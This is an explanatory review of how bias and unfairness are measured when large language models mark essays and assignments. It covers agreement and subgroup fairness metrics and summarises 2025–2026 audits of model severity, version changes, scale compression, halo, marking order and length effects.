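# Bias and fairness in large language models that judge student work

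## When is a mark from a language model biased, and how is unfairness measured?

Automated scoring is the use of computer programs to mark work that has no single right answer, such as essays, short written answers and recorded speech. Researchers have built such programs since the 1960s. Older ones, including the e-rater engine of the American testing organisation Educational Testing Service (ETS), measure features that engineers chose, such as grammatical errors and vocabulary. They weight these features so that the resulting marks are close to those people gave. Large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write replies to instructions, can mark an essay from written instructions without first training on marked essays.

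An LLM grader is a language model that receives a task, a piece of student work and a rubric (a written guide to what each score level requires) and returns a score. That score can be wrong in several ways, not all of which are unfair to a particular group of students. Most of the methods for telling these errors apart come from research on human examiners and older automated scoring engines.

### From prompt to score

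Plasencia-Calaña (2025), in *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring*, tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. The prompt described the model as "an expert evaluator of student essays" and instructed it to apply the attached rubric impartially and give the score in a fixed, machine-readable format. The rubric runs from 1 to 6, where 3 means "developing mastery". One student argued that schools should allow phones outside lessons. Human raters and the model both gave the essay a 3. The model's stated reasons were a vague position, limited organisation, simple vocabulary and several grammatical errors.

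The raters' 3 is the human reference score against which the model's score is compared, though it may itself be wrong or biased. As Plasencia-Calaña points out, the model's reasons do not necessarily explain how it arrived at its score. A researcher who wants to know whether a grader is fair therefore has to examine many scores rather than rely on the reasons given for them.

### Random error, severity and differential severity

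The error on one essay is S − H, where S is the model's score and H is the human reference score. It is negative when the model marks lower than the human raters did.

Suppose two equally large groups of students, A and B, write essays on a 6-point scale, and the human raters give each group a mean of 4.0. The model gives group A a mean of 3.2 and group B a mean of 2.9. Group A loses 0.8 points on average and group B loses 1.1. The error on any one essay then has three parts:

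S − H = −0.95 (everyone) + 0.15 (group A) or − 0.15 (group B) + random error

The first part is severity, the grader's overall tendency to mark below the reference. Here it is 0.95 points, halfway between 0.8 and 1.1. The second part is differential severity, the difference in severity between groups whose work is of equal quality. Here it is 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3 points. The rest is random error, which raises some marks, lowers others and averages out to zero.

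A severity of 0.95 on a 6-point scale is a bad fault. It could fail a good many students who ought to pass. But it falls on everyone alike, and so does random error, which takes no account of who wrote the essay. Only the 0.3 points mean that two students whose work the human raters judged equal can expect different marks because they belong to different groups. (Uniform severity can still have unequal results. If the pass mark is 3 and more of group B's essays sit just above it, more of group B will fail. The harm is real, though the model has treated equal work equally.)

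Human examiners have the same faults. In its overview of rater errors, ETS lists inconsistency separately from stereotyping, which it describes as a preformed impression of a group that affects how a rater judges its members. An LLM grader can produce the same pattern in its marks without anything like an impression of the group, if it takes points off for a feature that the group's work contains more often.

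### What the test is meant to measure

Whether such a deduction is unfair depends on the construct, the skill or knowledge that an assessment is meant to measure. *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring* (Madnani, Loukina and colleagues, 2017) defines a fair test as one where differences in scores come only from differences in skills that belong to the construct. In its example of an English proficiency test, candidates whose first language uses the Roman alphabet have an advantage over those who grew up with another script, but the advantage is allowable because it is relevant to understanding English. Earlier research had found that screen resolution affected scores on some tests. Such an effect would be unfair on an English test because screen resolution has nothing to do with proficiency in English.

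A model that deducts a point for wrong verb endings is marking properly in a language test, even if second-language writers lose the point more often, because the test measures that skill. The same deduction is improper in a history test whose rubric rewards evidence and the explanation of causes. A student who makes these errors would get a lower history mark than a classmate who understands the causes of a war equally well. If second-language writers make more of these errors, the result is differential severity against them.

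Many rubrics fall between these cases because they count grammar as one consideration among several. The dispute is then whether the model deducts more for grammar than the rubric warrants. Essay length raises a similar problem. Madnani and colleagues note that proficient writers tend to write more, so length correlates with good human scores and is arguably part of the construct, but a grader that relied mainly on length would not mark fairly.

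A gap between two groups' average marks is not in itself evidence of bias, because groups have unequal social, economic and educational resources and some difference in performance is expected. Researchers therefore usually compare the model's scores with human scores for the same work and check whether the difference between them varies by group.

### Measures of agreement

The most common measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which penalises large disagreements between two raters more than small ones:

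QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays to which one rater gave score i and the other gave score j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each score, and N is the number of score levels. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a 6-point scale, a one-point disagreement has a weight of 1/25, a two-point disagreement 4/25 and a five-point disagreement 1, so a two-point disagreement counts as much as four one-point disagreements. In Plasencia-Calaña's tests, GPT-4o-mini, given the rubric but no marked examples, reached QWKs between 0.25 and 0.58 on 15 essay topics.

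The standardised mean difference (SMD) expresses severity in units of the spread of scores:

SMD = (mean of S − mean of H) / standard deviation of H

An SMD of −0.5 means that the model marks half a standard deviation too low. Some researchers divide by a pooled standard deviation instead. Another variant, used for subgroups, converts the human scores and the model's scores to standard units, using each set's own overall mean and standard deviation, and then averages the difference within each group. This conversion removes any severity that applies equally to all students.

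The correlation coefficient measures only how closely the human and model scores follow a straight line, so subtracting the same amount from every model score doesn't change it. Suppose human raters give three essays in each group a 3, a 4 and a 5. The model gives group A's essays 2.2, 3.2 and 4.2, and group B's 1.9, 2.9 and 3.9. The correlation within each group is 1. Anyone who checked fairness by comparing these correlations would miss that the model scores essays 0.95 points lower than the human raters on average, and group B's essays 0.3 points lower than group A's.

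*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) uses a statistic that detects errors correlation misses. The proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE) measures how much better the machine predicts the true human score (the average that a great many raters would give) than a method that assigns every essay the overall mean. It equals the squared correlation minus two penalties, one for a wrong average and one for a wrong spread. A grader with a high correlation can therefore have a PRMSE of zero if its average mark is far enough off.

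### Measures of group differences

The mean absolute error difference takes the average size of the errors in each group, ignoring their direction, and subtracts:

MAED = mean of |S − H| in group A − mean of |S − H| in group B

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring*, applied this measure to 20,626 essays, subtracting the less privileged group's error from the more privileged group's. A positive value therefore means larger errors for the privileged group, but it doesn't show whether those errors helped or hurt that group. The sign is easy to misread, and Yang and colleagues interpret it in two opposite ways.

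Yang and colleagues also used three measures from *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019). All three use regression, which estimates how well one quantity predicts another, and R², the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for. An R² of 0 means that knowing a student's group does not help predict the grader's error.

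- Overall score accuracy (OSA) is the R² from predicting the squared error, (S − H)², from group membership. It picks up a grader that is less accurate for some groups.
- Overall score difference (OSD) is the R² from predicting the signed error, S − H, from group membership. It picks up a grader that marks some groups higher or lower relative to human raters. (Plasencia-Calaña describes this one as using the absolute error, which would lose the direction. The original keeps the sign.)
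- Conditional score difference (CSD) takes two regressions. The first predicts S − H from the human score alone and the second from the human score and the group together. CSD is the rise in R² from the first to the second, so it picks up different treatment of students with the same human score.

High values are bad on all three measures, despite their names. None of the three shows which group is disadvantaged, so one also has to look at the group averages or the regression coefficients.

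The table below shows how the measures behave when the example includes realistic noise. Suppose that scores in each group have a standard deviation of 1, that model and human scores correlate at 0.85 within each group, and that the random errors follow a bell curve. The middle column gives the results under these assumptions. The right-hand column gives the results after adding 0.95 to every mark to correct the severity, which is the simplest form of calibration (adjusting a grader to match human scores on a sample).

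| Measure | Model means 3.2 and 2.9 | After adding 0.95 to every mark |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation within each group | 0.85 and 0.85 | 0.85 and 0.85 |
| Correlation, both groups together | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| QWK, both groups together | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| SMD, both groups together | −0.95 | 0 |
| Subgroup SMD in standard units, A and B | +0.15 and −0.15 | +0.15 and −0.15 |
| MAED (A minus B) | −0.27 | 0 |
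| OSA | 0.06 | 0 |
| OSD | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| CSD | 0.07 | 0.07 |

QWK is very sensitive to the model's general severity but hardly at all to the difference between the groups. If the model had given both groups a mean of 3.05, its QWK would have been 0.59 instead of 0.58. The PRMSE in the middle column is about −0.2 if we treat the human scores as free of error. Despite the model's correlation of 0.84, giving every student a 4 would therefore have produced smaller squared errors.

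In the right-hand column, after the repair, group A gets 0.15 points too much and group B 0.15 too little. The errors are now equally large in both groups, so MAED and OSA drop to zero, and a report that gave only those two measures would make the grader look fair. The gap between the groups is still 0.3 points, but only measures that keep the sign of the error show it.

Some studies instead use equalised odds, a measure from machine learning. It compares, across groups, how often students who deserve a given score receive it and how often students who do not deserve that score receive it. The measure suits cases where a grade boundary matters more than the average.

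### The Williamson framework and its thresholds

To decide how large a discrepancy must be to cause concern, most studies use the guidelines in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012), which were written for machines that score high-stakes tests alongside people. Williamson and his colleagues asked for five kinds of evidence: that the machine suits the purpose of the test, that its scores agree with human scores, that they relate sensibly to independent measures, that they hold up across tasks and test forms, and that the consequences for the population and its subgroups are acceptable.

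Casabianca and colleagues give the thresholds that testing programmes took from the framework:

- A QWK or correlation between machine and human scores of at least 0.70. Squared, that is roughly half the variance in scores.
- A drop of less than 0.10 from the QWK between two human raters to the QWK between machine and human. If two people agree at 0.80, the machine has to stay above 0.70.
- An overall SMD of less than 0.15 in either direction.

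The threshold is stricter for subgroups. Loukina and colleagues, citing the same framework, treat an absolute SMD above 0.10 in any group as a concern that needs further evaluation.

The subgroup SMD is one of four checks that Hao, Cui and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT*. An evaluator compares, across groups, the standardised difference between human and machine scores, the strength of the association between the two sets of scores, the reliability of the machine scores, and how well those machine scores predict something else, such as a second human rating or an outside criterion.

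In the worked example, the unrepaired grader meets the threshold for correlation but fails on QWK and overall SMD, which is one reason why correlation alone is poor evidence. The repaired grader passes all of the overall tests comfortably and fails only on the subgroup SMDs, which exceed the threshold at 0.15 in each direction. Subgroup differences also occur with real students. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) investigated notable gaps between e-rater and human scores for certain demographic groups on the GRE, the American test for admission to graduate school.

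The thresholds are conventions, and they can give conflicting results. Casabianca and colleagues found a test question with an excellent QWK of 0.86 and an excellent SMD of 0.01, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) says there is generally no single acceptable threshold, because the right one depends on the construct, the use of the scores and the harm a wrong decision could cause. A gap that hardly matters in feedback on a draft may be unacceptable in an entrance exam. Hao and colleagues add that these measures cover only part of fairness. In testing theory, a fair score also has the same meaning and the same proper use for every group, and a machine that reproduced human scores perfectly could still fail to meet that standard.

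### When the groups differ in average skill

The two groups in the example had the same average score from human raters, but real groups often do not, and then the fairness measures can contradict each other. Loukina and colleagues showed this with 26,710 spoken answers from an English test, which human raters had scored from 1 to 4. The speakers were divided equally among six first languages. The researchers built several artificial graders whose workings they knew completely and applied the fairness measures to them.

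One of these graders added random noise to the human score. It had no information about anyone's language, so it could not treat speakers of different languages differently, and its scores correlated well with the human scores (0.83). Yet German speakers had an SMD of −0.13 and Japanese speakers +0.11, both beyond the 0.10 threshold. Noisy predictions drift towards the middle of the scale, so weak answers score too high and strong answers too low. German speakers averaged 3.35 and Japanese speakers 2.29, so the German speakers' scores tended to be too low and the Japanese speakers' too high. When the researchers drew a sample in which every language had the same distribution of human scores, the SMDs shrank to less than 0.02.

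German speakers would still have received lower marks, with their mean falling from 3.35 to 3.16. The grader needed to be more accurate, especially at the ends of the scale. Looking for a feature of German accents that lowered their marks would not have helped.

Another artificial grader scored people only on their home country and the country where they sat the test, and not on anything they said. Its OSD was 0.002, close to perfect, because each group's average score was about right, but its CSD was 0.207. A strong speaker from a country with low average scores could not have received a mark that reflected their ability.

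Loukina and colleagues then turned to a real scoring engine, which used 77 features of speech, and tried two ways of making it fairer:

| Version of the engine | Correlation with human scores | OSD | CSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 features | 0.71 | 0.017 | 0.062 |
| Without the features most tied to first language | 0.67 | 0.045 | 0.030 |
| A separate model for each first language | 0.72 | not significant | 0.135 |

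Each change improved one measure and worsened the other. Loukina and colleagues do not rank the definitions in principle, though they consider a grader with a poor CSD unacceptable in a high-stakes international test. That seems right, because CSD comes closest of the three measures to testing whether equal work gets equal marks.

Any study that relies on CSD can mistake noise in the human scores for bias, because CSD treats the human score as the student's true level. A single human score is noisy: where two raters scored the same answer in this data, their scores correlated at only 0.66. Suppose a German speaker and a Japanese speaker each received a 3 from one rater. Because German speakers score higher on average, the German speaker's 3 is more likely to be too low, and the Japanese speaker's 3 too high. A machine that measured both students perfectly would, on average, score the German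 speaker higher, and CSD would show a bias. The full engine did score German speakers higher and Japanese speakers lower than others with the same human score. Some of that difference may be bias and some may be noise in the raters' scores. Averaging several human ratings of each answer would help to tell the two apart.

### Two ways to look for unfairness

Most studies of LLM graders use one of two designs. In the first, the researcher changes one feature of a piece of work, has the model score both versions and compares the scores. The change may be to the text itself, such as added spelling mistakes or dialect grammar, or to an identity cue, such as a name, a race label or a type of school. An identity cue is information about the student rather than about the quality of the work.

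Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, recommend routinely editing essays to check whether their scores change as they should. Ten random typos should barely change a score for overall writing quality, while fifty should lower it. Which edits should be harmless depends on what the score is meant to measure, so for a grader that assesses spelling, they suggest replacing words with synonyms.

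This design isolates the cause of a difference in scores. If only the name at the top of the essay changes and the score consistently drops, the name caused the drop. The researcher does not need human scores, since the essay is equally good both times. Changing only one feature of the text itself is harder, because a version rewritten in dialect may also be shorter or less clear than the original. An LLM grader may also give the same essay different scores on different runs, so one pair of scores proves little. Debelak and Ziegler advise repeating the prompt and looking at the spread wherever a system's output varies. Even a well-run experiment measures only the effect of an edit, not how often real students' work has the feature in question or how much a group loses overall.

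The second design takes real work with human scores and compares the model's errors across groups, using the measures described above. Debelak and Ziegler propose the mean signed error in each group, which should be close to zero. This captures the whole discrepancy that students would meet in practice, but does not show what causes it. Group B may, for example, write more informally, choose other topics, or cluster at one end of the scale. Any bias in the human scores also affects the result. If raters and model are equally harsh on the same group, the comparison will not reveal the bias.

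A study may also find no significant difference because its sample is too small. In the worked example, the random errors have a standard deviation of about 0.55 points. With 25 essays per group, the 95% confidence interval around the difference of 0.3 points runs from roughly 0 to 0.6, so a study of that size could easily miss a substantial difference. With 400 essays per group, the interval narrows to between 0.22 and 0.38.

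The two designs are most useful together. Suppose an experiment shows that a certain informal construction lowers an essay's mark by 0.5 points, and in a sample of real essays it appears in 40% of group B's work and 10% of group A's. The construction then accounts for 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.15 points, half of the 0.3-point gap, and the other half has some other cause.

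## Which scoring habits distort marks for everyone?

Scoring habits that affect everyone's marks, such as severity, can still hurt one group more than another if the groups write different kinds of essays or if their essays reach the grader in different ways. Researchers measured several of these habits in 2026, but almost none of the researchers had data on students' backgrounds, so they can mostly only infer how much the habits disadvantage particular groups.

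### An audit of 12 models

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 language models for the faults that human examiners have. The models came from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, with none from OpenAI or Google. They scored each of 2,377 essays at least three times, and the whole exercise cost about $460. Of the essays, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies. The other 1,400 were English essays from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a 2012 competition for scoring programs. Two trained raters had independently scored each English essay.

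Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the data, a practice called pre-registration. This stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The safeguard is weaker than usual here, because Sunkavalli's own records are the only evidence of the plan's date, and the copy in a public archive dates from after the data collection. Sunkavalli also worked as the sole author and relied heavily on language models for the analysis and drafting. In the study's favour, several of the pre-registered predictions failed, and the paper reports these failures as prominently as the successes.

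### Severity

The table shows each model's average difference from the human reference on the ENEM essays, which have a maximum of 1,000 points.

| Model | Difference from human reference | Correlation with human totals | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 | .38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 | .33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | .53 | .38 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | .49 | .24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 | .36 |
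| Nova Pro | −63 | .51 | .31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | .51 | .32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | .55 | .36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | .52 | .32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 | .35 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 | .18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 | .25 |

The most lenient and most severe models are 219 points apart, yet all the correlations fall between .47 and .56. A school choosing by correlation would see no difference between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, which both have a correlation of .53, even though Sonnet marked the same essays 149 points lower on average.

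Trained human raters differ much less in severity than models do. On the ASAP essays, the two human raters' average scores differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the gap between the most lenient and most severe models was 15–33% of the range. Comparing standard deviations is fairer, because the first comparison uses the extremes of 11 models but only two people. By that measure, the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much.

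The Portuguese reference scores are a weak point because they come from websites where students submit practice essays for correction, and the data give one set of scores per essay with no record of who awarded it. Whether Sonnet 4.6 is really 189 points too harsh depends on those scores, but the 219-point spread stays the same when Sunkavalli measures each model against the average of all the models instead.

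A model's severity also depends on the instructions, so a severity figure from one rubric is a poor guide to the same model's severity under another. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the models kept almost the same order from lenient to severe (a rank correlation of .89, where 1 means an identical order). When the English rubric was reworded, the correlation was only .56. Asking for a single overall score on the ENEM essays, instead of five separate ones, shifted some models' severity by more than half a standard deviation.

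Scoring an essay several times and taking the average makes the mark more stable but does little to correct these distortions. Nine of the 12 models were already consistent enough with themselves after one reading, and the other three were after two. But the best model came closer to the human raters than the raters came to each other on only one of the four ASAP sets.

Sunkavalli had also predicted that correcting for severity would change which models scored best on QWK. No reversal in the ranking was larger than chance could produce, though the test could only have detected differences above about .11. Severity matters most where a mark counts as an absolute number. On one ASAP set, with a pass mark of 4 out of 6, each model failed essays that one of the trained raters had passed, and these made up between 11% and 86% of the whole set, depending on the model. Essays that the other trained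 rater failed and the first passed made up 4% of the set.

Differences in severity could become group unfairness if schools use different models. If one district marked with Llama 3.3 and a neighbouring one with Sonnet 4.6, equally good ENEM essays would be marked about 219 points apart on average. If the districts also differed in income or ethnicity, those groups would be treated differently too. This is an inference, because neither set of essays came with demographic data and nobody in the audit compared schools.

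### Changes of model version

The same problem can arise within one school when a company updates its model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models:

- Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5: marks rose by 45 points.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6: marks fell by 133 points.
- Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6: marks fell by 19 points.
- Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite: marks rose by 125 points.
- Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick: marks fell by 71 points.

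All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and they followed no common direction, even within the Sonnet family. Agreement with human scores, measured by QWK, clearly moved in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had expected it to stay level while severity changed. A school that tracked QWK would therefore have had some warning. The audit also tested direct ways to monitor and correct the shifts. All the models ran on one Amazon platform, so changes in its software may have contributed to the shifts. Claude Sonnet 4 has no English results because its provider withdrew access between the Portuguese and English scoring.

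A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would record a drop of 133 points, about three-quarters of a standard deviation, with no change in the students' writing. If the update came while a single year group was being marked, and the newer version was harsher, students whose work arrived after it would lose marks that their classmates kept. Some of these students will have extensions because of illness or disability, and others will be resitting. Both of these effects are inferences.

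### Scale compression

Scale compression raises the marks of weak work and lowers those of strong work. The effect appeared very large on the ENEM essays, where the models scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human reference on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below it.

Much of the models' apparent leniency on weak essays and harshness on strong ones may be a statistical illusion. An unusually low human score is partly bad luck, so a second marker, human or machine, will on average give that essay a higher mark. Likewise, an essay with an unusually high score will on average get a lower mark from a second marker. Sunkavalli checked for this on the ASAP essays by sorting them by one rater's score and comparing the models with the other rater, whose errors did not affect the sorting. On two of the four sets, all 11 models were still harsher on strong essays than on weak ones.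 Another set showed no such pattern, and on a set of long narratives the models were more generous to strong essays than to weak ones.

*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) also found compression, with newer models but a weaker check on the human marks. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities (Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham). The models gave work that people had marked below 50 about 12 points more than the human markers did, and First-class work (70 or above) about 12 points less. A ten-point difference between two human marks became a difference of 2.5 to 3 points in the models' marks.

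That last figure is the slope of the line that best predicts the model's mark from the human mark, and two things determine it:

slope = correlation between S and H × (standard deviation of S / standard deviation of H)

If a second human marker used the same spread of marks as the first, and their marks correlated at 0.7, the slope of the second marker's marks against the first's would also be 0.7. The second marker would then also seem to pull marks towards the middle. Corsi and colleagues could not repeat Sunkavalli's check because each psychology assignment has only one human mark.

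The ratio of the standard deviations is better evidence, and it ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. Random error widens the spread of human marks, so even a grader that gave every essay its true mark would have a ratio below 1. If two markers' scores correlate at 0.7, that ratio would be about 0.84, the square root of 0.7. Noise in the human marks could therefore explain all of the mildest compression in the psychology data, but not all of the strongest, even if agreement between markers was as low as 0.47, the lowest figure that Corsi and colleagues cite for core psychology units.

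Using several models at once did not cure the problem, because all three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, against 19% if their errors had been independent. (Some of this overlap may again come from the human marks. If a marker was too generous, three accurate models would all look too harsh.)

ChatGPT behaved similarly on bioscience essays. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year essays from a British university on seven criteria. The human marks averaged 66.1. When each essay had a fresh chat and the model saw only the rubric, GPT-4o's marks averaged 1.2 points higher, which could be due to chance, and GPT-5.1's averaged 3.6 points lower. But across all the ways of prompting, individual essays got up to 24 points less or 21 points more than the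 human mark. Kay and colleagues' statistical model predicts that ChatGPT would give about 66 to an essay with a human mark of 50, and about 67 to one with a human mark of 80.

Agreement on the overall mark also hid disagreement on the criteria. GPT-4o's near-perfect average included marks for presentation that were 8 points too low. But the sample is small, and only one academic had marked each essay. Kay and colleagues also chose the essays to cover a wide range of those marks, which strengthens the statistical illusion. The narrower spread of ChatGPT's marks appeared on every criterion and is better supported than the figures for 50 and 80.

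The prompt also affects how much a model compresses marks. In Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, the human scores for one large set of American school essays had a standard deviation of 1.01. Scores from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, had a standard deviation of 0.72 with a brief prompt and 0.91 with the full rubric.

Suppose a grader compresses marks by moving each one 40% of the way towards 60. A group that averages 68 drops to 64.8, losing 3.2 points, while a group that averages 62 drops to 61.2, losing 0.8. The group with more strong writers loses more on average, but this is not differential severity, because equally good work still gets the same mark. A student would need work worth about 77 to get a First. Strong students in the lower-scoring group lose just as much as other strong students, and they may depend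 more on a top mark for a scholarship. Weak students gain marks and may lose the extra help a low mark would have brought.

These consequences for groups are inferred, but Corsi and colleagues were able to test part of the reasoning. The models' average error was 8.3 points at Manchester Metropolitan and 5.2 at Cambridge. Manchester had more very high and very low marks, where compression causes the largest errors, but that explained only 0.4 points of the gap. The rest came from poorer accuracy at Manchester on work in the same grade band. On average, the models under-marked students at both universities by similar amounts, about 2.7 points at Manchester and 2.5 at Cambridge. The prompts gave the models each university's usual distribution of marks, which may have kept these two figures close.

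### Halo

Halo occurs when a grader's general impression of an essay affects its scores on separate criteria. An elegantly written essay may get extra marks for evidence it does not contain. Scores on different criteria should be somewhat related even without halo, since good writers tend to do well on most of them. Sunkavalli therefore removed the effects of each essay's overall quality, each grader's severity and each criterion's difficulty, then measured how strongly the remaining variation in scores was correlated across criteria.

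In the comparison planned in advance, the average was .26 for the models and .15 for trained human raters. This only just passed the margin that Sunkavalli had set, and it compared models on Portuguese essays with people on English ones. So Sunkavalli had the models score the same English essays on the same criteria as the people, and the result reversed:

| Essay set | Models' median | The two human raters |
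|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
| ASAP set 8 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

No model showed more halo than the more affected of the two people on either set. Sunkavalli ran this check only after seeing the first result, and the human raters' own figures changed a great deal with the method of calculation, so the paper treats the question as open. There is at any rate no good evidence that these models are worse than trained people in this respect. (Asking for each criterion in a separate request reduced the halo further.)

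Even an ordinary halo effect could matter for second-language writers. Rubrics often score language and content separately so that a student with good ideas and weak grammar gets credit for the ideas. If weak grammar also lowers the content score, that student loses marks twice for the same weakness. Sunkavalli did not know the writers' first languages, so could not test this.

### Earlier work in the same session

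Teachers who use a chatbot may paste in one essay after another without starting a new chat. The model then receives the earlier essays and its marks for them along with each new essay.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, tested whether a model grades reports differently when it marks them all in one session. They used 50 reports by graduate students of software engineering in Hong Kong. Grok-4.1-Fast, the only model used, graded the reports separately, then in one continuing session in alphabetical order of file name, then in another in reverse order, with three runs of each. Grades in both kinds of session differed significantly from the separate grades (p < .001). The overall level of grades did not differ significantly between the two orders (p = .151).

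The ranking of students also changed. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, the separate grades agreed with those from the alphabetical session at only .37 and with those from the reverse session at .51. The two sessions agreed with each other at .53. Repeated runs without a history, on the full set of 180 reports, had agreed at .67 or better. The order seems to have moved individual students up and down in the ranking without raising or lowering marks overall.

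Zhou and colleagues also found that separate grading was best at spotting weak work. It placed 42% of the reports with low human grades in the bottom fifth, compared with 33% and 25% in the two sessions. These percentages suggest there were only about a dozen such reports, so the differences may amount to only one or two students.

When Kay and colleagues had ChatGPT mark all 50 bioscience essays in one chat, its average mark rose to about 7 points above the human average with both GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. That was about 6 points higher than in fresh chats for GPT-4o and 11 points higher for GPT-5.1. The marks were also more compressed than under any other condition. The essays always came in the same order, and the researchers did not analyse whether marks rose as the chat went on.

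Outside student grading, *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) examined having a model judge many items in one prompt to save money. Even after a majority vote over 15 random batches, 8–18% of decisions differed from those the model reached on each item alone. Both the neighbouring texts and the model's own earlier decisions contributed to the differences.

The direction of the influence is less clear. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* is about research proposals.

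In a 2026 paper, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted or rejected the same 30 proposals in 200 random orders. It accepted 73.0% of proposals that came straight after a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Some of this 6.4-point gap, possibly as much as 3.4 points, would arise even if order had no influence, because the 29 other proposals are slightly stronger on average when the one just judged was rejected. *AMEL* (2026) tested three small models. Their verdicts drifted towards "no" when the items ran from clearly good to clearly bad, but the later items deserved worse verdicts anyway. There was no significant drift when good and bad items alternated.

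Order can also matter when a model sees several answers side by side. In *AGENTS-AS-PEERS*, a study without students, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models score one another's answers out of 10. The answer shown first scored 0.39 points higher than it did in a random order. That answer always came from the same model, so the effect may be partly specific to that model's answers.

The order in which a class's work is marked is rarely random. Surnames from a given language tend to cluster at certain letters, and students with jobs or caring duties may submit later. If marks drift during a session, marking in alphabetical or submission order could create differences between groups. This is an inference, and the comparison of the two alphabetical orders in Hong Kong found no significant difference in overall marks.

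### Longer answers

Human markers also tend to give longer essays higher marks, and sometimes with good reason, so the useful comparison is whether a model does it more than they do. The answer varies by essay set. Kucia and colleagues calculated the correlation between word count and score for people and for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Essays | Human scores | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| American school essays (ASAP 2.0) | .71 | .47 |
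| Essays by learners of English (DREsS) | .37 | .39 |
| Essays by learners of English (ELLIPSE) | .18 | .33 |

Kucia and colleagues take the first row as a sign that the model resists a human tendency to confuse length with quality. But the model's marks may just contain more random error, which would weaken their correlation with everything, including length. The last row is harder to explain this way, because there the model's marks correlate with length more strongly than people's do.

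The evidence from the psychology assignments is also mixed. Corsi and colleagues combined 33 measures of the writing into six broader ones. The measure of length and density of information was the strongest predictor of both human and machine marks, with similar coefficients (0.98 for human marks and 0.84 for machine marks). Because the machine marks were less spread out, this measure explained a larger share of their variation. Sentence complexity predicted the machine marks but had no detectable relation to the human ones. OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, an earlier report on the same assignments, described the link between length and human marks as negligible. The later analysis is more careful because it considers the measures together and allows for differences between universities, but its measure mixes length with content.

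All of these are correlations. A more direct test is to add words to an answer and score it again, as *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) did with one LLM-based scoring system for written answers to scenarios. Padding the answers with meaningless text did not raise their scores. Repeating text generally lowered them, whereas in earlier studies of older scoring engines it had raised them. For research papers rather than student work, *MMReview* (2025) found that models, unlike human reviewers, gave longer manuscripts higher scores, although longer papers may differ in other ways.

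A grader that over-rewards length would disadvantage students who write slowly in a timed exam, including many second-language writers and some disabled students. None of these studies measured this disadvantage.

### Text written by a language model

A student's essay may now contain sentences that a language model wrote or polished. If graders prefer such text, they reward the use of a tool as well as the student's skill.

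There is little direct evidence for student essays. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which LLM graders rated essays by GPT models more favourably than essays by people, and a 2024 study in which GPT-4 gave higher scores to text that is easier for a language model to predict. These higher scores may not be bias, because the model's essays may meet the rubric better. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) notes that essays by language models can match or beat students' grades because rubrics describe features of a finished text that a model can produce reliably. To show bias, a study would have to find that LLM graders favour model-written essays more than human graders do when both score the same texts.

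Studies of models judging other models suggest some preference for model-written text. In the tests by Margalit and colleagues, most of the 12 models scored their own answers higher than the other models scored those answers, though several showed no gap or the opposite. A model that scores all answers leniently would produce the same pattern without favouring itself. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that models share a preference for text by language models, with no detectable extra preference for their own. If that holds for essays, a school could not avoid the problem by marking with a different company's model from the one its students use.

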